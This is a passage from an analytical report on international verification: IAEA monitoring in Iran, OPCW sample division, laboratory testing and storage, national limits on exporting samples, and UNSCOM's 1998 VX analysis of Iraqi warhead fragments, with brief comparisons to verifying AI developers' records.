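By September the storage media needed replacing. A new joint statement, quoted by the Iraqi broadcaster Alghadeer TV, allowed inspectors to service the equipment and change the media, which would remain in Iran under joint IAEA and Iranian seals. Signatures could reveal altered pictures, and the joint seals could reveal that one side had opened the storage without the other, but neither could oblige Iran to hand over the recordings.

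Crisis Group reports that inspectors serviced the equipment from 20 to 22 September at every necessary location except a centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said this exclusion broke the agreed terms. Iran's representative replied that the workshop was under security and judicial investigation and that the terms did not cover it. The two sides later agreed on new cameras there. Grossi said these would let the agency "resume" continuity of knowledge, but they could not record what the workshop had made in the meantime.

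A transfer at the Natanz site in April 2022 shows how the agency avoids such a gap when the host cooperates. IAEA seals on a group of machines there showed that nobody was operating them. Iran asked for cameras on 9 April. The agency finished installing them on 12 April and only then removed the seals (IAEA, 2022), so the machines were always covered by either a seal or a camera.

Two months later, on 8 June 2022, the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticising Iran over undeclared uranium, and Iran ended the cooperation by deciding to remove the additional monitoring equipment. This equipment included 27 cameras but excluded about 40 others covered by the safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. On 9 June inspectors took down the first cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Esfahan. They stored the cameras and their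 data at the same sites under IAEA seal, Murphy (2022) reported. Grossi described the chance of reconstructing continuity of knowledge as "very, very small" and expected it to be gone in three to four weeks.

### Why the knowledge cannot be restored

In its May 2025 report to the Board, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA stated that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore that continuity. The IAEA attributed the loss to more than four years without the additional monitoring, but in its September report under the same title, it attributed the loss to the removal of the equipment in June 2022. The difference affects how useful the withheld recordings might have been, since they could cover only the period before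 the removal.

An inventory depends on everything that has happened since the last reliable count:

*stock now = stock at the last check + items made or acquired − items used, lost or exported*

As an invented example, suppose inspectors verified 1,000 rotors in February 2021 and the workshops could make up to 100 a month after that. By the May 2025 report, about 51 months later, Iran could have had anywhere from 1,000 to 6,100, ignoring breakages. If it then showed inspectors 3,000, they could count them all correctly and still not know whether it had as many as 3,100 more elsewhere.

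If Iran released all the recordings, covering roughly the first 15 months, and they showed that the workshops had made exactly 40 rotors a month, the possible total would narrow to between 1,600 and 5,200. The 36 months without cameras would still leave far too much uncertainty to rule out a hidden stock.

Other sources of information cannot fill the gap. In 2025, the agency could tell from satellite images that Iran's heavy water plant was still running, but it could no longer verify production or stocks. Workshops that make centrifuge parts are even harder to monitor this way, because they can look like any other workshop. Iran's production records might help, but inspectors would have little to check them against.

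The uncertainty matters because a state could install uncounted centrifuges at a site it has not declared. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could provide no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory because it had had no access to the relevant workshops since February 2021. Access to other sites also fell sharply after the military strikes of June 2025, and by November 2026 inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since the strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

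### A copy that the host cannot withhold

Iran deprived the IAEA of this information by keeping the recordings, and did not need to forge a picture or break a seal. A valid signature lets the agency trust a file it receives, but does not help if the host holds the only copy and refuses to release it. Signed logs from AI training runs would have the same weakness if they stayed on the developer's own servers.

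As a partial remedy, a camera could send the hash of each picture abroad while the picture stays in the country. A hash reveals nothing useful about the scene, so a host worried about secrecy might accept this more easily. If the host later released the pictures, the agency could confirm that they were complete and unchanged. But nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash, so the agency could detect that pictures had been deleted but could not recover them.

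The stronger remedy is to send the pictures themselves. The agency already collects data remotely from unattended equipment in many facilities, which also gives it early warning of equipment failures. The IAEA says that remote data collection and its other monitoring equipment have played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge at plants its inspectors could not easily reach, particularly in Ukraine. If a host cuts the connection, the agency keeps everything it has already received and knows when the gap began.

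The host still has to agree to a live link. Iran would almost certainly have refused one in February 2021, because it wanted to withhold the recordings from the IAEA until it got relief from sanctions. The agency had to choose between recordings it might never see and no recordings.

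## The OPCW's samples, from the site to two laboratories

Iran could withhold its camera recordings from the IAEA because it held the only copy. OPCW inspectors avoid this problem by dividing a chemical sample at the site. The inspected state keeps one portion, and the inspectors can take others to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there recode these portions, add blanks and controls, and send them to at least two outside laboratories.

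### Collecting and dividing the sample

The basic rules are in Part II of the Verification Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors choose what to inspect (paragraph 45), but staff of the state or the facility take the sample, at the inspectors' request and in front of them (paragraph 52). Inspectors may take it themselves only if both sides have agreed beforehand. Having the host take the sample makes it harder for the host to blame the inspectors for contamination, but it also gives the host a chance to cheat, so the inspectors have to watch closely. Special rules for particular kinds of inspection take precedence over these (paragraph 66).

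The host state's representatives may also observe all the inspectors' verification work (paragraph 49), keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate, and attend any analysis at the site (paragraph 54). Within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, the team hands over its preliminary findings and a list of the samples it is taking away, and the state's representative countersigns the document (paragraph 60). The signature shows only that the representative has seen the list, but a state that had signed would find it awkward to claim later that one of the samples came from somewhere else.

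An OPCW overview from about 2014 gives the usual quantities: 250 millilitres of water, 250 grams of soil, but only 2.5 millilitres of a liquid that may be a chemical weapon. If inspectors suspect a pure agent, they dilute it where they find it. They then divide the sample into eight portions, or aliquots:

- one for the inspected state, as a reference sample
- two for analysis at the site
- five in reserve for analysis elsewhere.

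If the team leader thinks outside analysis is necessary, he or she recommends it to the OPCW's Director-General.

The state's portion is most useful when the sample is a well-mixed liquid, because soil is harder to divide evenly. If 250 grams of soil is split into eight portions of about 31 grams, a single droplet of agent could end up in just one of them. A state that honestly finds nothing in its own portion therefore hasn't necessarily refuted the results from the laboratories that tested the others.

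### Transport, recoding and the 2003 exercise

The Director-General has primary responsibility for keeping samples secure and intact, and must set up a strict system for handling and transporting them (paragraph 56). The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a full trial of that system, in which a practice sample travelled from Singapore to the Netherlands and then to laboratories in South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

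A laboratory in Singapore prepared the sample, an organic liquid. On 24 January 2003 the exercise's team leader faxed the Director-General for permission to send the sample abroad, and described its appearance to the OPCW's laboratory over a secure telephone line. The next day the leader divided the sample into vials, sealed them and packed them in a transport container.

While the container was on its way, the OPCW's laboratory prepared two kinds of lookalike samples. The control contained a known amount of either a chemical listed in the convention or a breakdown product of one. The blank was a similar liquid without any such chemical. Staff tested both with three techniques before using them, and again after dispatch.

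The container arrived at 12:30 a.m. on 30 January, and staff locked it in the sample archive. In the morning they checked the seals and weights of five vials. Weighing strengthens the check because someone who replaced the contents would also have to match the original weight. Staff then packed three containers, each with one vial of the real sample, one control and one blank that looked the same, and kept the two spare sample vials.

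The OPCW uses the same arrangement for real investigations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* says that authentic samples arrive in sets of three unidentified containers. The OPCW's laboratory also gives the samples new codes before sending them out, according to a diagram in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (2024) by Bekiroğlu Ataş, the head of a Turkish designated laboratory.

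In the exercise, staff in the Netherlands made the blank, so it had never been to Singapore. It could not reveal contamination from a dirty bottle there or from an accident with the samples on the first flight, either of which would have misled all three analysing laboratories. To detect such contamination, the inspectors would need to carry a blank to the site and back.

All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control and reported nothing in the blank. They also found the same listed chemical in the real sample. One laboratory found a second listed chemical after heavily concentrating the liquid. The OPCW counted all three reports as meeting the limit of 14 days from receipt. However, its chronology shows the British report reaching the Director-General after 18 days and the South African one after 17, so the OPCW may have counted the days to submission rather than to delivery.

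The exercise also exposed several faults:

- **Building security.** The OPCW had added cameras, seals on windows and a two-person rule for the archive only three days before the container arrived. It concluded that a real investigation would also need guards around the clock until the samples had been destroyed.
- **Secrecy.** The designated laboratories had not yet signed secrecy agreements, and the procedure for sending confidential results back was incomplete.
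- **Transport.** Any airline or pilot may refuse to carry such samples. No available carrier flew from Singapore to the Netherlands, so the container went through Luxembourg. A missing airport clearance later delayed the American shipment by three days, and bad weather held up the British one overnight.

Such delays give an unstable chemical more time to decay. The exercise was also easier than a real dispute, because every government involved was cooperating and nobody was trying to interfere with the sample.

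### How a laboratory identifies a chemical

The main technique combines gas chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a mixture, with mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of their fragments. A chemist usually extracts the sample into a solvent, then injects a little of the solution into the instrument, where it vaporises. Helium carries the vapour through a long, coated tube. The chemicals come out at different times, depending on how easily they evaporate and how strongly they stick to the coating.

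Konopski, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *OPCW Proficiency Test*, describe how OPCW staff worked through a test from 2000. Their tube was 30 metres long and a quarter of a millimetre wide. Because exit times vary between instruments, chemists convert them into a retention index, using simple hydrocarbons as markers:

*index = 100 × [n + (N − n) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)]*

Here *t* is the exit time of the unknown chemical, *t₁* and *t₂* are the exit times of the markers just before and after it, and *n* and *N* are the numbers of carbon atoms in those markers. If the unknown comes out at 12.4 minutes, between a 10-carbon marker at 12.0 and an 11-carbon marker at 13.0, its index is 1,040. Another laboratory using the same type of coating should get nearly the same index.

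As each chemical leaves the tube, a beam of electrons breaks its molecules into charged fragments. The instrument records how many fragments there are of each mass, and the chemist compares this pattern with known ones. *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the OPCW's database held more than 6,000 such patterns and 5,200 retention indices. Related chemicals can break up in similar ways, so the retention index provides a second check. Charging the molecules more gently often leaves them whole, so the instrument can measure their total mass.

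Other substances in a sample can hide the evidence. In the 2000 test, the soil contained a lot of fuel oil and the water contained polyethylene glycols, so the chemists had to clean both first. Some breakdown products of nerve agents don't evaporate, so chemists have to convert them into compounds that do. Konopski and colleagues warn that an unconverted acid can stay in the instrument, react during a later injection and then look like part of the wrong sample. They converted suspected acids before injecting anything, and diluted their samples as much as they could.

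To count in these tests, an identification should have consistent results from at least two different techniques. The laboratory also has to submit its evidence, such as spectra and comparisons with known substances, so that others can check it. If no database contains the chemical, the laboratory can synthesise it and check whether it behaves identically to the chemical in the sample. Designated laboratories therefore need to be able to synthesise chemicals as well as analyse them.

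### When the two laboratories disagree

The annex requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site (paragraph 57). According to Timperley and colleagues, the two are in different countries and work without knowing each other's results. The OPCW accepts that a chemical is present only if both confirm it.

This rule protects the accused state from one laboratory's mistake, but it makes real traces easier to miss. If a chemical is so dilute that each laboratory has an 80% chance of finding it, and their chances are independent, both will find it only 64% of the time. The second chemical in the 2003 exercise would not have met the rule, although it may well have been a real impurity. The other laboratories could have missed it because they concentrated the liquid less. When laboratories disagree, the chemical remains unconfirmed, but the laboratory that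 reported it may still be right.

Two laboratories is the minimum, and the spare portions make it possible to involve a third. The laboratories must return whatever they don't use (paragraph 57). The final inspection report must include their results and details of their equipment and methods (paragraph 58), which gives an accused state something specific to challenge. The OPCW does not publicly disclose which laboratories it used. This secrecy probably makes it harder for governments to put pressure on them, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether any of them had a conflict of interest.

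The OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) asserts that designated laboratories' findings will always be scientifically accurate, and that their procedures protect the analysis from any suggestion of tampering. This is too strong, since no laboratory is always right. Several of the advisers also worked at institutes in the network. The OPCW's own tests are a better guide to the laboratories' reliability.

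### Earning and losing a place on the list

To become a designated laboratory, an institute needs accreditation to an international quality standard and at least two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. It must normally take a test every year to keep its designation.

The organisers send each participant two sets of vials, each with a sample, a blank and a control, according to Bekiroğlu Ataş. The participant has 15 days to find the chemicals that the organisers have added, one or two of which are often missing from the databases. Bekiroğlu Ataş summarises the grades as follows:

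| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | All added chemicals identified, with sufficient data |
| B | All but one |
| C | More than half |
| D | Less than half |
| F | Failure, for example because of a false positive or a late report |

The most recent environmental test whose results can be compared here with the laboratory list ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and used seven chemicals. The OPCW (2026) awarded 12 As, 8 Bs, 3 Cs and 2 Ds to the 25 regular participants. Two more laboratories received As for preparing the samples and evaluating the results.

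The participants lost 28 points out of a possible 175. They lost 23 of those because a laboratory reported the right chemical without enough data to prove it, and the other five because a laboratory did not report the chemical. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals and scored zero. This strictness makes sense for evidence in a dispute, because a government that rejects a finding will want to see the proof.

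A laboratory that reports a chemical absent from the sample fails the whole test and loses its designation, according to Timperley and colleagues. The penalty for missing a chemical is much lighter, so a laboratory in doubt has good reason not to report one. This incentive favours the accused state, as does the rule that both laboratories must agree.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of 23 March 2026. Four were temporarily suspended, so they stay on the list but receive no real samples. The four whose recent grades fall short of the standard are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. China, Russia and the United States each have two laboratories on the list, and Iran has one. A state would therefore find it hard to dismiss the whole network as a tool of its rivals, though it could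 still distrust the two laboratories that tested its sample.

Blood, urine and other biomedical samples have their own tests and a separate list of laboratories. Unlike soil, these samples can show that a person was exposed to an agent, but the concentrations may be below one part per billion. In the environmental test that Konopski and colleagues describe, the added chemicals were at least a thousand times more concentrated. Some agents also bind to proteins in the body, and laboratories can detect the bound agent for longer than the free agent.

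The 2025 biomedical test used two Novichok nerve agents and a breakdown product of each. The OPCW (2025) gave an A to 22 of the 24 regular participants and a B to one. The other, a Moroccan police laboratory, failed because it missed all four chemicals and reported two that were not there. For the next round, the OPCW (2025) arranged for a British laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese one to help evaluate the results. The OPCW (2026) reports that it is also working towards an official test for biological toxins and ran a second trial, on ricin, between August 2025 and March 2026.

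As in the open tests for uranium laboratories, participants know they are being tested and can assign their best staff. The unmarked blanks and controls that accompany a real sample are a better check on how the laboratory performed in that case.

### Decay and storage

A sample can change even if nobody touches it, because many chemical warfare agents react with water or oxygen. A laboratory may then find only their breakdown products. The OPCW's advisers estimated in 2016 that the original chemicals in its stored samples might last from weeks to several years, and in some cases decades.

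The breakdown products can still identify the agent. Sarin, a nerve agent, reacts with water to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which then turns more slowly into methylphosphonic acid. The phosphorus-carbon bond survives both steps. The first product is fairly specific to sarin, but the second is weaker evidence because other nerve agents produce it too. After the attack on Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013, United Nations investigators found sarin in the soil, along with both products and an impurity from its production. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

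The advisers recommended testing samples as soon as possible, and gave storage conditions for those that have to wait:

| Sample | Recommended storage | Expected stability |
|---|---|---|
| Extract in dichloromethane | Glass, in the dark, at 4°C | Up to one year |
| Soil, metal or paint | Sealed glass or plastic, at −18°C | Up to six months |
| Urine or plasma | Plastic, at −80°C | Up to several years |

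The advisers recommended refrigerating whole blood at 4°C rather than freezing it. They said laboratories should test wipes within a month, or extract them into a solvent and store the extract. They also recommended dividing large samples before storage, so that staff don't have to thaw and refreeze the whole sample each time they need some. At the time, the OPCW kept its samples at room temperature or 4°C, which was too warm for several types of sample.

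A trace of agent in the state's own portion can break down or stick to the walls of its container, so a later test may find nothing even though the first result was correct. Finding no agent in soil that was kept warm for two years, for example, would not show that the OPCW's laboratories were wrong. A fair comparison requires both sides to record how they stored their portions and to test them at about the same time.

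### Linking a sample to its source

Identifying sarin does not show who made it. In chemical forensics, analysts look for clues to its origin in the rest of the sample, such as leftover ingredients, by-products, solvents and stabilisers. The isotope ratios of the agent itself can also help. Drug investigators already use similar methods to connect seizures of heroin or cocaine to production sites.

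The OPCW's scientific advisers examined this possibility in a working group on investigative science, which issued its final report in December 2019. The group concluded that finding where an agent came from could be feasible, and that matching samples from separate attacks and tracing them to a production site would greatly help an investigation. It advised the OPCW to bring its sampling up to best forensic practice and to manage investigation data separately from routine inspection data. It also recommended a further study, which led to the April 2026 report on chemical forensics.

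That report sharply distinguishes identifying a chemical, which gives a definite answer, from tracing it, which gives a degree of confidence. The OPCW team that investigates responsibility for attacks in Syria has already compared impurities between samples and had agents made by a suspected production route to see whether the results matched.

One way to express confidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a match is under two explanations:

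*likelihood ratio = chance of a match if the source is the same ÷ chance of a match if the sources differ*

In an invented example, two samples from the same batch match 95% of the time, and investigators find no match when they compare the attack sample with 20 unrelated batches. With so few comparisons, the true rate of accidental matches could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), so the ratio might be only about 7. If none of 300 unrelated batches matched, the upper limit would fall to about 1%, and the ratio would be at least about 95.

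Chemical weapons investigators are usually closer to the first situation. Attacks are rare, and governments hesitate to share data on production methods because the data could help someone make a weapon. The advisers proposed a dedicated database, with ways to conceal which state or laboratory supplied the data. They also suggested adding forensic samples to the proficiency tests, although few laboratories took part when the OPCW tried this before. Laboratories still need common rules for reporting how confident they are.

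If investigators match an attack sample to a sample from a government's stockpile, that government can challenge the history of either one. The investigators therefore need a reliable custody record for both, even if the stockpile sample was collected years earlier for a different purpose.

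## Legal limits on taking samples out of a country

The OPCW usually sends samples to the Netherlands and then to outside laboratories. The United States and India forbid by law the export of samples collected on their territory, so inspectors there have to rely on laboratories in the host country or on instruments at the site.

### Why hosts object and inspectors insist

By-products and leftover ingredients in a chemical sample may show a competitor how a company makes a pesticide or a drug. Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, quotes this concern from the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, but considers it exaggerated because the OPCW had handled vast amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. Samples could also expose military secrets. The isotopes in a speck of uranium, for example, could reveal something about the fuel in a navy's submarines.

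A host may also fear that someone abroad will falsify the result. The convention lets the host's representatives watch any analysis at the site, but not in a foreign laboratory. The host's main protection is the portion of the sample it keeps. In 2003 the OPCW acknowledged that its members, despite intense negotiation, had not agreed on how to protect the integrity and confidentiality of samples sent elsewhere. A host therefore had a reasonable argument at the time against letting samples leave.

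Inspectors want to take samples out of the country because permanent laboratories have better instruments and can apply several techniques to the same material. They also want the analysis to be independent. Chemists in the host's laboratories, however skilled, often work for the government under suspicion. Almost everyone would believe them if they reported a nerve agent, but the accusing state would probably not believe them if they reported finding nothing.

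### The American ban

The U.S. Senate (1997) approved ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, subject to conditions that bind the President. Condition 18 required the President to certify, before the United States joined, that no sample collected in the country under the convention would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. President Clinton made this certification in a document published by the U.S. Congress.

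Congress then put the ban into the 1998 law that implements the convention. Under the U.S. Code, no sample from an inspection in the country may be "transferred for analysis to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". The provision has no exception for challenge inspections or for inconclusive results. It also lets the site's owner or manager decide whether its staff, the inspectors or someone else takes the sample.

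Other conditions show that the Senate had little trust in the OPCW to protect American secrets. Under one, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution if an OPCW employee leaked a company's confidential information and caused the company a loss. It would do so until the OPCW lifted the employee's legal immunity or the company was satisfied.

The ban complies with the letter of the two-laboratory rule, because the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced on the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires inspectors to use designated laboratories but does not require these to be abroad. The United States has two designated laboratories. In 2006 they were an Army centre in Maryland and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies.

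However, the annex also has the OPCW's Director-General choose the laboratories. Only two are available, which leaves the Director-General no choice, and both work for the government being inspected. If either were suspended after a bad proficiency test, the OPCW could not follow its own rule without breaking American law. The ban also weakens the OPCW's coding of samples, because both laboratories would know that a sample came from the United States.

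It is less clear whether the ban is compatible with the convention as a whole. Article XXII prohibits reservations to the convention's articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with the convention's purpose. The sampling rules are in an annex, so the ban's compatibility depends on how important analyzing samples abroad is to that purpose. The Senate asserted its right to attach reservations regardless of Article XXII.

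The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2003 briefing for Congress, reports that supporters of the treaty wanted to amend this and other "treaty-breaking" provisions. They argued that keeping the analysis in the United States undermined confidence in inspections and gave other countries an excuse to do the same. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* adds that members of Congress were defending the secrets of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry, which had all accepted the convention's verification measures and thought the existing protection was enough.

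The US ban on sending samples abroad seems to have done little practical harm so far. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and inspectors sample only occasionally at industrial sites. But the ban would do the most harm in a serious dispute, possibly to the United States itself. If a rival falsely accused the United States of making nerve agents, a clean result from two American laboratories would persuade few governments that already doubted the country. The President could not resolve this by sending a sample abroad unless Congress first changed the law.

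### India's ban and Britain's preference

India adopted a similar rule three years after the Senate's vote. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* gives parts of the convention the force of law, including the two-laboratory rule. But section 19(7), in the text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, forbids sending any sample that inspectors take to a laboratory outside India. Tucker describes this as an imitation of the American condition, which suggests that the critics were right that the condition would give other countries an excuse.

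India can satisfy both provisions only while it has at least two designated laboratories in good standing. This constraint matters in practice because one of the four laboratories under suspension in March 2026 was Indian.

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* does not ban taking samples out of the country outright. Samples are analysed at the site if it has the facilities, or at another suitable location if it does not. If there is no suitable location, samples may go to OPCW-designated laboratories "in extremis", as agreed by the British authorities. According to the guide, member states cannot refuse sampling altogether.

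### Analysing a sample at the site

The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for samples to be analysed on site "where possible". Inspectors may bring their own approved equipment or ask the host to analyse the sample while they watch. The American guide also offers a mobile Army laboratory, which can be used when equipment is missing or to check the inspectors' result.

The inspectors' main instrument is a portable version of the gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer that designated laboratories use. In 2007 the full kit weighed 1.5 tonnes. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the instrument's detection limit at 1 to 10 parts per million and noted that it could show whether a listed chemical was present, but not how much. One milligram of nerve agent mixed evenly into 250 grams of soil is 4 parts per million, so the instrument might miss it.

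The inspectors calibrate the instrument with a known mixture and load the OPCW's library of chemical patterns. They run clean solvent, then blanks and samples, and finish the day by running the known mixture again. If the instrument fails to identify it, they have reason to doubt the day's results.

The American procedure slightly changes the usual division into eight portions by reserving four for laboratories elsewhere instead of five. The inspectors and the host hold the fifth jointly, so neither can later accuse the other of having had it alone.

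Other parts of the procedure favour the host. The company specifies the sampling points for the site's facility agreement, which the United States concludes with the OPCW. American officials negotiate which chemicals the inspectors may look for. They also propose that the company first analyse its own sample from the same point, with the officials present. This helps an honest company prepare for a confusing result, but it would also warn a dishonest one.

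#### Limiting what the instrument can show

A host can ask the inspectors to run their software in a "blinded" or restricted mode. The instrument still measures everything in the sample, but the program compares the measurements only with the OPCW's library and hides the rest, including a company's secret ingredients. The program reports a listed chemical if the match scores above 80%. This score measures how similar two patterns are, not the probability that the chemical is present.

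In restricted mode, inspectors cannot detect a weapon that is not in the library. When Tucker was writing, most of the Novichok nerve agents were missing from the convention's lists, and members added several groups of them only in 2019. A state that wanted to cheat would have had good reason to choose one of these agents. Restricted mode also hides the impurities that could link a sample to a particular production method.

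The restriction can hurt an innocent host too. If a harmless ingredient has a pattern very similar to that of a listed chemical, a library that holds only listed chemicals will wrongly give the listed chemical as the closest match. A larger library might contain the harmless ingredient and match it correctly, so Tucker suggests that open analysis could be in the host's interest.

Some measures protect secrets without hiding so much. Tucker proposes that inspectors analyse samples openly but leave behind every sample and any part with residue on it, and erase their storage media before leaving. Britain already checks that inspectors' hard drives have been erased. The OPCW's advisers recommended in 2003 that the library include some unlisted chemicals that could serve as weapons, with the sensitive data kept confidential. Proposals to analyse AI records inside a developer's facility involve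 a similar compromise.

Restricted mode is easiest to justify in a routine inspection, where the inspectors are checking for undeclared listed chemicals. If a state requested a challenge inspection because it suspected a new agent, the inspectors could insist on open analysis and report any refusal to the Executive Council. When the OPCW investigates an alleged attack, it does not limit the search to listed chemicals.

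### Rokkasho's laboratory

The IAEA also analyses some samples on the host's premises, though at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant the main reason is speed. The plant is designed to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from up to 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, and a 1% error in measuring a year's output would be 80 kilograms, ten times that. Inspectors therefore need many precise measurements, and flying every radioactive sample to Austria would be slow and expensive.

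The IAEA and the Japanese authorities therefore share a laboratory at the plant, where the agency's analysts can test the samples themselves. This is much stronger than leaving the testing to the host. The agency can also send some samples to its own laboratory in Austria as a check.

The samples are most vulnerable on the way to the laboratory. They come from the operator's tanks through the operator's sampling equipment and pneumatic tubes, where someone could dilute the solution or switch the vial. Even a perfect analysis would then be useless, so the agency has to monitor that equipment as well as the laboratory.

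Rokkasho is a good model for measuring declared material in bulk, but it would be a very poor place to look for single particles on a swipe, because a building that handles plutonium by the tonne has many possible sources of contamination.

### Parchin, 2015

Samples from Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, left the country, but Iranian staff collected them. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in one building there to test explosives for a nuclear weapon, and it asked for access in early 2012. Iran refused, and satellite images then showed extensive construction and earth-moving work around the site.

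In July 2015, alongside the wider nuclear agreement, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan to resolve questions about Iran's past work. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin. That September, Iranian staff took samples by wiping surfaces in a building there. A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said no IAEA inspectors were present. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, visited the building on 20 September and said the next day that the agency had monitored the process and could confirm that the samples were authentic.

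The IAEA said it could check samples taken by a state's own staff in several ways, including filming the swiping, tracking its location by satellite, choosing the exact spots unpredictably and sealing the cloths immediately. The arrangement was confidential, so outsiders could not tell exactly which of these methods it had used.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, said he knew of no similar concession to another country. Critics worried that the Iranian staff could swap a cloth, avoid a dirty corner or wipe too lightly. The IAEA replied that it remained responsible for the sampling and had followed established practice. Continuous video and immediate sealing guard fairly well against a swap but less well against the other two problems, because a camera cannot easily show how hard someone is wiping, and an inspector in the room might notice a corner that the camera missed.

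The IAEA gave the results in GOV/2015/68, its report of 2 December 2015. The laboratories found two particles that appeared to be *anthropogenic uranium*, meaning uranium that has been chemically processed. The particles had the isotopic composition of natural uranium. The agency considered two particles too few to indicate that anyone had used nuclear material there. Amano's party had seen no explosives chamber. Iran said it had used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but the agency concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support this. It also said that the work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

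These results are mild evidence against a swap, since an Iranian official who had substituted clean cloths would presumably have chosen ones that fitted Iran's account. They are not evidence that the building had always been clean. Critics argued that the two particles warranted more sampling, and the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2016 that American officials thought the particles probably came from past weapons work. The IAEA's Board had already closed its inquiry into that work on 15 December 2015, without an agreed explanation for the particles.

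The argument about who took the swipe samples probably received too much attention. Iran had more than three years between the first request and the sampling, and even the agency's best inspectors could not have collected dust that was no longer there.

The table compares these arrangements with the OPCW's usual one.

| Arrangement | Who collects | Where the analysis is done | Who keeps a portion | Doubts left open |
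|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, usual off-site analysis | Host's staff, watched by inspectors, or inspectors by agreement | At least two designated laboratories, in different countries | Host and OPCW | Contamination before the sample was divided; leaks of secrets |
| OPCW in the United States | Whoever the site's owner or manager chooses | At the site or in American laboratories | Host and OPCW, plus one portion held jointly | Independence of the laboratories |
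| OPCW in India | Inspectors may draw samples | At the site or in Indian laboratories | Host may keep one | Independence and number of the laboratories |
| OPCW, restricted search at the site | Usually host's staff, watched by inspectors | Inspectors' own instrument | Host and OPCW | Unlisted agents, small traces and false matches |
| IAEA at Rokkasho | Operator's equipment, monitored by the IAEA | Shared laboratory at the plant, with some checks in Austria | IAEA can send some samples to Austria | Tampering between the tank and the laboratory |
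| IAEA at Parchin | Iranian staff, monitored by the IAEA | Laboratories outside Iran | Not public | Quality of the swiping; cleaning before the visit |

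## Iraq, 1998: three laboratories test for VX

The OPCW accepts a chemical as present only if two laboratories find it. The rule works because both laboratories receive portions of the same sample. In 1998 the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to oversee Iraq's disarmament, sent samples from different pieces of destroyed missile warheads to laboratories in three countries. An American laboratory found traces of the nerve agent VX on the first pieces. No laboratory clearly found VX on the later pieces, and investigators never established why.

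### Iraq's account of its VX

Iraq had changed its declarations about VX before. It declared some research in August 1991 but did not declare any production until August 1995. By June 1996 it had raised the declared amount from 240 kilograms to 3.9 tonnes, as UNSCOM (1998) recorded in its February evaluation.

Iraq still denied having used VX in weapons. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM, gives the fullest account of Iraq's position. Iraq said its VX had been less than 50% pure and had spoiled quickly, so it had filled only three aerial bombs and one rocket warhead, to test how well the agent kept in storage.

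In April 1997 UNSCOM took samples from the production equipment and from the dump where Iraq said it had poured VX away. An American laboratory found VX breakdown products in both sets of samples, and Iraq accepted the results as proof of its account. But some of the soil also contained DCC, a stabiliser that slows the decay of VX. Iraq said it had bought 2 kilograms of DCC and used only 2 grams, in laboratory experiments. UNSCOM found traces spread too widely and deeply for 2 grams to explain. It also thought DCC would preserve VX of less than 40% purity for only a few weeks, so Iraq might have been stabilising purer VX.

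The dispute then moved to 45 "special" warheads for Iraq's Al Hussein missiles. Iraq had blown them up in 1991 without inspectors present and buried the remains in the desert. Iraq said 25 had held biological agents and 20 had held a mixture of two alcohols, which form sarin-type nerve agents when combined with a second ingredient. Neither filling would leave traces of VX.

### The American result

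UNSCOM decided in April 1998 to test fragments of the warheads outside Iraq. Iraq at first refused to let samples leave the country, but they went to the United States in May. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), dated 6 October, gives the number of fragments as 44. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), which includes the report of an expert meeting, gives it as 46. The difference may be a clerical error, but a custody record should make clear how many items went to the laboratory.

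The US Army laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland finished its analysis on 10 June. It found VX breakdown products on 11 fragments, according to Inter Press Service. Press coverage archived by Global Policy Forum quotes the laboratory's confidential report as listing "significant amounts" of VX disulfide and stabiliser. VX disulfide comes from the sulphur-containing part of the VX molecule, which sarin lacks, so it is much better evidence of VX than the breakdown products that several nerve agents share. The chemicals also resembled those from Iraq's dump.

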